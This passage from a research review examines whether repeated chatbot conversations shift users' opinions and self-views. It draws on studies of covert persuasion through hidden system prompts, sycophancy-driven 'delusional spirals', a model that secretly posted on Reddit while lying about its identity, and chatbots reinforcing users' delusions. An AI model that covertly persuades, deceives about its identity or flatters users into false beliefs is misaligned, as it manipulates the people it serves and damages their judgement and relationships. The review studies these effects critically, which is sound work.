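One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. Participants in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and a set of suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen, and the share who had seen a mention rose to 60% by the end. Even so, participants averaged only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

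The rarity of such arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that when the instruction caused people to receive at least one, it moved them by 0.068 SD, still only a fifth of the overt effect. A sentence or two in passing is also limited exposure. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 per overt one.

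Users also partly noticed the persuasion. The stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased (by 0.12 SD) and more intent on persuading them (by 0.13 SD) than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had used it just as much. A company that pushed harder to increase *b* might lose users before its influence on them could accumulate.

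### How far the experiment counts against accumulation

A hidden instruction like the one tested is unlikely to shift the average user's views on a similar subject by more than about 0.07 standard deviations in eight weeks. This gives less reason to fear that a company could quietly shift its users' politics by editing a prompt, especially since the researchers did a lot to make persuasion easy.

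The evidence against growth is weaker. Each weekly estimate has a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04 SD, about the size of the final effect, so a steady climb from zero to 0.034 SD could easily have produced the same flat-looking series.

Another test compared people with more and fewer opportunities for persuasion. The researchers took each participant's conversations from the first four weeks and reran them with the stealth instruction to predict how often the chatbot would bring up UBI. The third of participants with the highest predictions later received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 in the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded. Each extra SD of predicted exposure changed the effect by −0.003 SD (interval −0.045 to 0.038).

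This result doesn't rule out an effect of dose, because the doses were close together. If the effect were proportional to the number of persuasive conversations, the top third would have moved by about 0.05 SD and the bottom third by about 0.02. The interval easily includes a difference of that size.

The researchers also looked at recency after seeing the results. They compared the stealth group with the others among people who had recently given the chatbot an opening to raise UBI, whether or not it did so:

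| Last opening before the final survey | Estimated effect (SD) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.122 | 289 |
| Within 24 hours | 0.099 | 623 |
| Within 7 days | 0.059 | 1,834 |
| All respondents | 0.034 | 2,566 |

Fast fading would produce this pattern, but these estimates do not show that recency caused it, because participants' own choices of what to discuss during the experiment determined their groups. Someone who asks about the economy the day before a survey may differ from other people in how easily a chatbot persuades them.

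A separate test by the same team better shows how long such effects last. In July, before the UBI experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health or to one that gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the subject. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.168 SD. Three weeks later, after the researchers had removed both chatbots' instructions, 0.101 SD remained, or about 60%. The effect stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The team hadn't registered this test in advance, but people discussed the subject at length, so the test is closer to Joan's evenings than the passing mentions of UBI were.

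Joan's situation differs from the UBI experiment in most other respects. She raises the quarrel herself, and the whole conversation is about it. Her chatbot usually supports her existing view, whereas the stealth chatbot always opposed its user's. The experiment covered one policy issue and did not measure self-understanding. Its hidden instruction was in a system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, so the result is weak evidence about a tendency that training has built into every reply.

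Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the study ended because the first effect was so small. So nobody knows how much of the overt conversation's 0.36 SD effect lasted.

### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

Researchers have followed up on single conversations in several other experiments, and how long the effects lasted varied widely. The value shift in the dilemma experiment by Rahman and colleagues had disappeared by the next dilemma, while other effects have lasted for months.

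The influence of a conversation can fade quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked for ten minutes to a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Their warmth towards Republicans rose by 0.46 SD relative to that of people who had chatted about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 0.05 SD and not statistically significant, although it was 0.12 SD when the researchers pooled the results with an earlier experiment.

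Changes in policy opinions seem to last longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, in a large British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in conversations about British policy. The models were more persuasive. Between five and ten months later, 2,782 of the people they or the humans had tried to persuade rated the same policies again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points out of 100 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The models had also raised far more money for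 a charity than the canvassers, but the researchers couldn't detect that advantage when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for AI (14%) as for humans (5%). They had reason to expect the AI effect to fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

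*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a trial with 400 participants on intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that their beliefs may be wrong. A reflective conversation with an AI raised it by 0.41 SD, and the researchers found no sign of decay two weeks later. Intellectual humility is a general trait rather than an opinion about a policy, so this trial may be a better guide to self-concept than the political studies. The effect may also have seemed to last because participants remembered how they had described themselves earlier.

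*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, with about 50 people. An index of how far participants' moral judgements had moved in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 immediately after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. But the index for the neutral chatbot also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between them went from 0.107 to 0.128, which is hardly a change in a sample this small.

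If a shift lost the same fraction of its size every day, each of these results would imply a daily retention, and so a final level for somebody who received a push of 0.01 SD every evening:

| Study and outcome | Share left | After | Implied daily retention | Final level (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, warmth | 11% | 1 week | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 60% | 3 weeks | 0.98 | 0.4 |
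| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, policy | 36–42% | 1 month | 0.97 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | 14% | about 10 months | 0.99 | 1.6 |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, humility | about 100% | 2 weeks | 1.00 | no limit |

The values in the last column range from almost zero to unlimited, so the evidence does not establish that small influences must add up or that they must fade.

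A constant rate of loss is also too simple to explain the two policy rows. If a shift kept 97% of its size from one day to the next, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained. The experiments differ in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that most of a shift fades within weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer.

For a person who comes back every evening, the part of each effect that lasts could matter more than the part that fades. If 14% of each 0.01 SD push were permanent and the rest faded by the next day, the lasting effect would be about 0.06 SD after Joan's six weeks and 0.5 SD after a year. This assumes that the hundredth conversation has as much lasting effect as the first, which no one has tested. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects as a question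 for future work.

### Repeated conversations and corrections

Few researchers have data on people who return to the same chatbot. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published a dataset on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations. Each person kept the same model and topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). After every conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their opinion and how strong their original convictions still were.

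Researchers can use these ratings to check whether people report less change in the fourth week than in the first, as they would if *b* shrank with repetition. They can't use them to measure directional influence, because the first rating records how much an opinion changed but not which way, and everybody talked to an AI, so there is no comparison group. The setting was also unusually argumentative, because the website prompted people to challenge the model and told the model to look for fallacies in each person's first message. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and those who stayed for four weeks may differ from those who left. *Talk2AI* describes how the team collected the data but does not estimate whether opinions kept moving.

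*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a shopping experiment with repeated sessions. It assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, one of four talking avatars, or a control group that had no conversation. All four avatars immediately made people choose more sustainable products. About two months later, after another session in between, only the group that had talked to a beluga whale still differed reliably from the control group. Half the participants had dropped out by then, so the other avatars may have had lasting effects that the researchers missed.

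A shift in belief can also end because someone reverses it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points.

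The researchers then told the people whose belief they had raised that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, again to below its starting level.

New beliefs from a chatbot are therefore not necessarily hard to change. The experiment shows how strong an opposing influence can be, but because the correction came immediately, it doesn't show whether the beliefs would have lasted from one day to the next. A belief that Joan has had six weeks to work into her explanations of other events could be harder to change.

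Joan may also never be corrected. Costello and colleagues knew which claims were false and told participants. In a third experiment, they instructed the chatbot to use only accurate information. It still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, partly by choosing true but misleading facts. If Joan's chatbot dwells on real slights and leaves out real kindnesses, a fact-checker would find no false statement to correct.

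In the same experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to sway. Someone who returns to a chatbot for months probably trusts AI more and uses it often, so the results are ambiguous about regular users.

### Does laboratory persuasion carry into ordinary use?

Nearly all the large effects of single conversations come from experiments in which researchers pay people to discuss a set topic. Several writers doubt that these results apply much to everyday life. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting somebody's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

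Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026 and finds very little. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, which cost at least $187 million in total, yet the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is suggestive, but an election result has too many causes to show whether advertising had a modest effect. Most of that money also went on adverts, which don't involve conversation.

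Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, likewise gives more weight to the weak signs of real-world impact than to the experiments, but adds that experiments can also underestimate AI. OpenAI had people rate GPT-4o's arguments against real posts from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly had the model post on the forum, it lied about who it was and reached the 98th percentile. Ethics rules keep most laboratory chatbots from using such deception.

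The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments are among the strongest evidence for AI persuasion, accept that a typical 14-minute conversation about policy is hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid. Velez and colleagues found a large effect when a persuasive conversation took place and a tiny one when it didn't, in the same pool of people. Nearly everyone in the dispute could agree that chatbots persuade people who listen, but that people seldom listen to political messages they don't want.

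Joan, however, opens the app herself and spends half an hour on the subject, so no campaign has to get her attention. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting made up about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude. Personal guidance made up roughly 6% in the sample described earlier. The sceptics' best argument, the one from attention, therefore has much less force for personal advice.

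Their other argument still applies. Joan has known Beth for years, so her view of Beth may be harder to change than a half-formed opinion about UBI. Her chatbot also hasn't been told to turn her against anyone, so its influence could be far smaller than in any of these experiments and might not push her in the same direction every evening.

### How many people a trial would need

Settling the question would take a trial that lasts for weeks, covers personal subjects and can detect small effects. For two groups of equal size, a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of *d* SD at the usual 5% significance level requires about

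- people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the four-in-five chance. An effect of 0.2 SD needs about 390 people per group. An effect of 0.05 SD is a quarter of the size, so it needs sixteen times as many, about 6,300.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by measuring opinions beforehand and adjusting for them, because much of the difference between two people after a trial was there before it. In the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measurements of each person's view and got a standard error of 0.018 SD. Their social media test had more respondents but no such adjustment, and its standard error was 0.037 SD. Halving the standard error without adjustment would take four times as many participants, so similar adjustments could bring 6,300 down to about 1,600. The gain would be smaller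 for questions that people answer less consistently. Trials also have to allow for dropouts. If half the participants are likely to leave, as in the beluga experiment, the trial has to start with twice as many.

Lasting effects are harder to detect than initial ones because only part of the initial effect may remain. Suppose a chatbot shifts users' beliefs by 0.2 SD and a quarter of that shift survives until the follow-up. A trial with 390 people per group and no adjustment has an 80% chance of detecting the original shift, but only about a 10% chance of detecting the remaining 0.05 SD. The researchers would most likely report that the effect had disappeared.

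## How users and chatbots reinforce each other's views

The retention formula keeps the push *b* fixed, but Joan's questions change as her views do. On the first evening, the chatbot calls her doubt about the quarrel understandable and adds a reason of its own, which leaves her slightly surer that Beth is the problem. By the tenth evening, she is asking why Beth keeps doing this to her. She now assumes that Beth is at fault, which she was still wondering about on the first evening, and if the chatbot simply answers her question, it accepts that assumption.

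Users and chatbots reinforce each other's views through a feedback loop, in which the user's views shape the chatbot's replies and those replies shape the user's later views. The loop is weak if either effect is weak.

### Adding mirroring to the retention formula

Let *k* be the extra push that Joan gets from each conversation for every SD she has already shifted. Then

- next shift = *r* × present shift + *k* × present shift + *b*
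- final level = *b* ÷ (1 − *r* − *k*)

With *b* = 0.01 SD and *r* = 0.9, as before:

| Mirroring (*k*) | Shift after 42 conversations (SD) | Final level (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | no limit |
| 0.15 | 1.35 | no limit |

A *k* of 0.05 doubles the final shift. At 0.1, the chatbot restores each evening what Joan loses overnight, so the shift grows without limit. A negative *k* describes a chatbot that pushes back harder the further she moves.

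These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *k* in real users. The formula is also unrealistic for large shifts. With *k* = 0.15, it predicts that Joan will have moved about 11 million SD after a year. In reality, nobody can be more than 100% sure of anything, and further agreement adds little to a view already held firmly. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a more realistic model, in which a user's opinion can settle in either of two states, one of them delusional. In this model, strong enough outside evidence can move the user out of the delusional state.

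Slow fading makes a loop much more powerful. At *r* = 0.97, roughly the value some of the policy experiments imply, a *k* of only 0.03 would remove the limit.

The size of *k* depends on both links. Suppose the replies move half an SD for each SD that Joan has shifted, and Joan moves 0.04 SD for each SD that the replies move. Then *k* = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. This feedback raises the final level from 0.1 to 0.125 SD at *r* = 0.9, but from 0.33 to 1 SD at *r* = 0.97.

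Mirroring doesn't favor any particular view. It amplifies random changes in users' views as well as the steady push, so users' views spread further apart. If each conversation also moves people at random by 0.1 SD, the spread of their shifts settles at 0.23 SD without mirroring and 0.32 SD with *k* = 0.05. When *b* is zero, this is entrenchment, and the average view doesn't change.

### A rational user can still spiral

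In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a loop like this could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. An ideal Bayesian always revises beliefs by the rules of probability, as Joan did when she worked out what she would learn from an apology by Beth. They use "delusional spiral" to mean growing confidence in something false during a conversation.

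Their model concerns a single yes-or-no fact. Let it be whether Beth can be trusted, and suppose that she can. Joan starts at 50%. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. Joan states a view, which she draws at random according to her present belief. If she is 70% sure that Beth can be trusted, she says so seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth. Joan and the chatbot both know how reliable such evidence is, but neither knows the truth.
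3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most increase Joan's confidence in the view she has just stated, even if the claim is false.
4. Joan updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that any given reply is sycophantic. The chatbot does not aim to turn Joan for or against Beth.

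Each report against Beth multiplies Joan's odds that Beth can't be trusted by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. The first report takes Joan from 50% to 60% sure, and a second takes her to 69%. When she has heard twelve more reports against Beth than for her, she passes 99%. Chandra and colleagues count the spiral as catastrophic at that point because a person that sure might act on the false belief.

The first step creates the loop. Once Joan is 69% sure that Beth can't be trusted, she says so in 69% of rounds, and a fully sycophantic chatbot confirms it every time. She would expect only about 54% of an impartial chatbot's reports to go against Beth, so she mistakes the extra ones for evidence that Beth can't be trusted.

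Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any users became 99% sure of the false claim. The share was reliably higher even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1. It reached half at a rate of 1, when the replies contain no information about whether the claim is true and the user's early remarks largely decide what they end up believing. A simulated chatbot that made random claims instead of agreeable ones also misled some users, but significantly fewer at every rate above zero. This comparison isolates the effect of feedback between user and chatbot, because random claims don't depend on what the user has said.

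The loop can keep a user believing a falsehood if the chatbot is sycophantic often enough. A user who is almost certain of the falsehood states it in almost every round. She then hears support for it in every sycophantic reply and in 40% of the impartial ones. This support outweighs the evidence against it once π, the share of sycophantic replies, is above one in six. Below that rate, the evidence would eventually change her mind, although the simulations still count her as a case if her confidence in the falsehood ever passes 99%.

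Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from inventing anything, though a sycophantic reply could still choose which of two true pieces of evidence to report. At least one of the two points towards the falsehood 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. Spirals became rarer but remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at π = 0.1. Limiting the chatbot to two pieces of evidence also understates the problem. With ten to choose from, it could find a true fact in favour of the false view more than 99% of the time, and a long friendship includes far more than ten incidents.

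The other remedy was to warn the user. The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it replies sycophantically, so she must infer both that rate and the truth about Beth from the same replies. The warning made spirals much rarer, but at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Spirals declined at higher rates because constant agreement makes sycophancy easier to detect.

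Even with the remedies combined, spirals exceeded the baseline at every rate from 0.2 upwards. With an informed user, the truthful chatbot was more misleading than the one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suggest that choosing which truths to tell leaves fewer signs of sycophancy than making things up.

### Do real users meet the assumptions?

The spiral occurs only if Joan treats the replies as a fair sample of the evidence, which they are not. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment on whether people make this mistake. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people in this kind of task guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.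 After each of the first two rounds, they received another sequence that fitted the actual rule.

| How the chatbot chose the sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As GPT-5.1 did without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 behaved much like the chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. No sequence was false, so only the selection of sequences misled participants, as in the truthful version of the spiral model. But their confidence rose by only about five points. Most of the difference between the groups came from people who saw random sequences and realised they had been wrong. A mirroring chatbot may therefore prevent doubt more than it creates conviction. The task was abstract, with nothing at stake, and 16% of the random-sequence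 group gave no final confidence rating.

The same paper contains a proof that shows why this kind of influence can be harder to detect. If a chatbot gives examples typical of whatever the user believes, rather than the most flattering claim available, the average belief across many users does not change, but individual users grow more certain. For example, 100 people might each start out 70% sure that Beth is innocent. If each conversation continues long enough, about 70 of them will become convinced that she is innocent and 30 that she is guilty, regardless of what she did. The martingale test would not detect this, because the average change is zero at every starting belief.

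Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found less sign that users and chatbots reinforce each other's views when people discuss their real opinions. They randomly assigned 200 people to an objective, unmodified, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic version of GPT-5.4-mini. Each person discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, for up to seven exchanges each. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, although the versions behaved very differently on standard tests. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the models' answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

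People who talked to the objective version were, however, more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the unmodified one, which again suggests an effect on doubt. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. The three larger experiments by Rathje and colleagues did find that a validating chatbot made political attitudes more extreme. The unmodified version was also a poor neutral baseline because it was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

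Other assumptions make the spiral model too pessimistic about ordinary users. In the model, Joan gets no evidence from outside the conversation and forgets nothing, so her retention is 1. The hundredth reply gives her evidence as strong as the first. The sycophancy rate, π, is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for several leading models, but Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, and neither figure directly measures π.

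The simulations by Chandra and colleagues establish that careful reasoning isn't sufficient protection against spiraling, but not that real people are at least as vulnerable as the ideal reasoner. The researchers go too far when they present this reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist. Someone who stubbornly ignores everything a chatbot says can't spiral, even though they reason worse than the ideal reasoner because they throw away real evidence.

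To test whether warnings help, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner with an added warning about harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners lowered moral trust in the chatbot, by 0.18 and 0.16 SD. But people's belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 and 0.09 SD, and neither drop was statistically significant. Their willingness to repair the relationship hardly changed.

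The banners may have had a small benefit, since the confidence intervals include a reduction of up to 0.2 SD in people's belief that they were right. Because everyone talked to the sycophantic chatbot, the experiment can't measure what fraction of its influence the banners removed. Still, a warning evidently doesn't turn most people into the informed user described in the model. The banners also didn't make people feel less understood or validated, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that sycophancy may work partly through those feelings.

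### How far the chatbot's position moves

Users' views appear to influence a chatbot's replies more than the replies influence users' views. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured both effects at once in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They recruited 266 people and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. One group read a fixed statement against their view. The other two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which began on the opposite side. In one of these groups, the model also had personal information about the participant.

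On a five-point scale, participants' opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after the fixed statement, 0.87 after the standard chatbot and 0.93 after the personalised one. These differences were not statistically significant. The model's stance moved by 1.19 points in the standard group and 1.48 in the personalised group. In the standard group, the gap between person and model shrank from 3.46 to 1.71 points, mostly because the model's stance moved toward the person's.

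Participants noticed much less of this movement than the researchers measured. A user could therefore think that a chatbot had changed its position after weighing the arguments, when it had mainly adapted to the person making them. Logical arguments, emotional appeals and personal stories, all of which Joan uses every evening, each preceded a shift in the model's stance about 40% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues told the model to take the opposing side, so some of its shift was probably concession from a position it had been assigned. Conceding also weakens the model's influence, because it stops arguing against the user's view. The figures for the human participants measure how much their views changed, but not in which direction, so they can't show whether people became more or less extreme. The experiment is good evidence that the model's replies adapt to the user, but little evidence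 that this adaptation then changes the user's views.

A model can change its position a long way without any human involvement. The 54.7% shift for GPT-5 comes from a set of experiments in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, where the researchers asked models to choose between two positions, filled their context with one of four kinds of material, and asked again. The figures are the percentages by which stated positions shifted:

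| Model | Debate | One-sided persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because debate and persuasion covered moral dilemmas and safety questions, while reading and research covered politics. In every conversation, the model was talking to another model. The researchers also chose safety questions on which models disagreed. But the differences between models are large enough to matter to a user, since after the same month of conversation, one product could echo the user's views much more strongly than another. Most of the change in stated positions came in the early rounds.

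*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift in a model's replies levelled off over many turns of rewriting and other tasks, and that reminding the model of its goal reduced the drift. In the formula's terms, this looks like a loop with *r* + *k* below 1.

Drift appears to be more persistent when it affects whether a model directs users towards other people in their lives or presents itself as their only support. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, used instructions to establish each stance early in a separate conversation, then replaced those instructions with generic ones and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index. They were fully established after about six turns and didn't deepen after that.

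By contrast, the effect of a single assertion on the model faded by about 80% per turn. Deleting the relevant turns from the context undid an established stance, but waiting didn't. An existing conversation with a dependent tone had a similar lasting effect, even without the special instructions. If Joan's chatbot has begun to tell her that nobody else understands her, changing the subject may not help much, but opening a new conversation should, unless stored memory brings the old tone back.

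Chen used small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and no human users. An AI judge scored the replies, and human raters agreed well about extreme cases but hardly at all about the replies in between, which are probably the most common in practice. The result is therefore more convincing for large differences in stance than for subtle ones.

Real transcripts also suggest that a chatbot's earlier replies strongly affect later messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The researchers used an AI classifier to mark each message that endorsed a delusion, then estimated how strongly such messages predicted later ones and how quickly the effect faded.

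The user's messages affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, with half the effect gone in less than one reply. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was from the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's accumulated effect on the user multiplied the odds by about 1.5. A statistical model that included this effect fitted the data far better than one without it.

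*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes how the chatbots adapted to users. They summarised what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages and gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5%. Often they did both, repeating the user's own idea back as something more important.

Mehta and colleagues can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. They tested whether one kind of message helps to predict another, and something outside the transcript, such as a worsening illness, could drive both sides of the conversation. The participants also donated their transcripts because they felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the transcripts are evidence that a loop can look like this but give little indication of how often one develops among people like Joan.

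### What simulated users can and cannot show

Much of the evidence for feedback loops comes from studies with no human user. The spiral model represents the user with equations, and other studies use a second language model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes one such test, SpiralBench, in which a model plays the user in 20-turn conversations. The conversations start from 30 prompts on subjects ranging from conspiracy theories to AI consciousness. GPT-5 grades every chatbot reply for behavior such as pushback, sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions.

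Simulations are good for studying the chatbot's half of the loop. Researchers can give two models the same difficult conversation, change one sentence and rerun the conversation thousands of times. They can also examine situations that would be unethical to create for a real person. They can use a mathematical model of a user to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, as when Chandra and colleagues found that truthfulness alone doesn't prevent a spiral.

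Simulations may misrepresent the user's half of the loop. A simulated user becomes more confident because a rule or prompt makes it do so, or because the model playing the user tends to behave that way. Language models can change their positions a great deal in ten rounds of debate, while the people in Jiang and colleagues' experiment changed theirs little more than people who had read a fixed statement. A simulated user could therefore give in where a real person would not, which would make the loop look stronger than it is. The simulation could also leave out things that make real people more vulnerable, such as loneliness or several nights of bad sleep.

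Mehta and colleagues suggest replaying real conversations or training simulated users on them. Replays use realistic messages, but the user's next message was a response to the original chatbot, so it doesn't show how they would have replied to a better one. A simulated user could respond to the new reply, but researchers would need to check its predictions against real people, ideally in a randomised trial, before using it to estimate *k*.

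### Helping users monitor their own thinking

In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose training users' metacognition, their ability to monitor and control their own thinking, rather than relying on changes to the chatbot. They accept that gradual change can be a form of learning, but they worry that a person may become more confident, or readier to act, without better evidence and without noticing.

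They identify four moments at which a simple rule might help. For Joan, the rules could look like this:

- Before she opens the app, she decides whether she wants a tool, an adviser or a friend. If the answer could affect a real decision, she also plans to consult an independent source.
- If a reply makes her feel very sure very quickly, she asks for the strongest argument on Beth's side.
- If she keeps asking the same question in new words, or once a week in any case, she stops and looks for other ways to see the quarrel.
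- Before she acts on a conclusion, she checks it with at least one independent source, and she waits if the stakes are high.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present this as a research agenda and have not tested it. Most of the rules require Joan to notice something first, but the proposal exists because people tend not to notice. A weekly review avoids part of this problem, as does a standing instruction to the chatbot to argue the other side, which Joan would only have to write once.

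The warning-label experiment is discouraging, but it tested only the effect of knowledge, without giving people anything to do. The number task comes closer to testing the second rule. People's confidence fell by 20.6 points when the chatbot chose sequences that contradicted their guesses, and rose by 9.5 when the sequences fitted. However, only 14.1% of those shown contradicting sequences found the number rule, compared with 8.4% of those shown fitting ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also received the counterexamples automatically, so they didn't have to remember to ask for them.

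People may not enjoy the extra disagreement either. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions, so Joan might soon delete her instruction for the chatbot to argue back.

People shown random sequences, which did not depend on their guesses, found the rule most often (29.5%). That favours the independent check over asking the chatbot for a counterargument, because the chatbot's case for Beth would still start from Joan's account of her. A mutual friend who was there when Beth let the secret slip may know something that Joan wouldn't have thought to type.

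## What chatbot memory adds

Stored memory can take away the fresh start Joan gets from a new conversation. If she says something about herself on one bad evening, the chatbot can go on using it as a description of her for months.

### One remark in four kinds of memory

In the third week, when Beth hasn't answered a message for two days, Joan types, "I always push people away." By the next morning she no longer believes it. A chatbot can bring a remark like this into later conversations in four ways, and one product may use all of them.

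During the conversation, the model can read the remark exactly as Joan typed it, along with everything else she said that evening. This includes her complaint about the unanswered message just before the remark and her laughing at herself a few minutes later. The remark can influence every later reply, but only until Joan opens a new conversation.

In retrieval, the system compares Joan's new message with stored transcripts and copies the most similar passages into the context. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) studied a voice agent that does this at every turn. Suppose Joan asks two months later whether to invite a new colleague to lunch. The search may return "I always push people away", because both messages are about getting close to someone. The quotation is accurate, but the model may not receive the complaint that came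 before it. The search also can't return Joan's change of mind over breakfast, because she never typed it.

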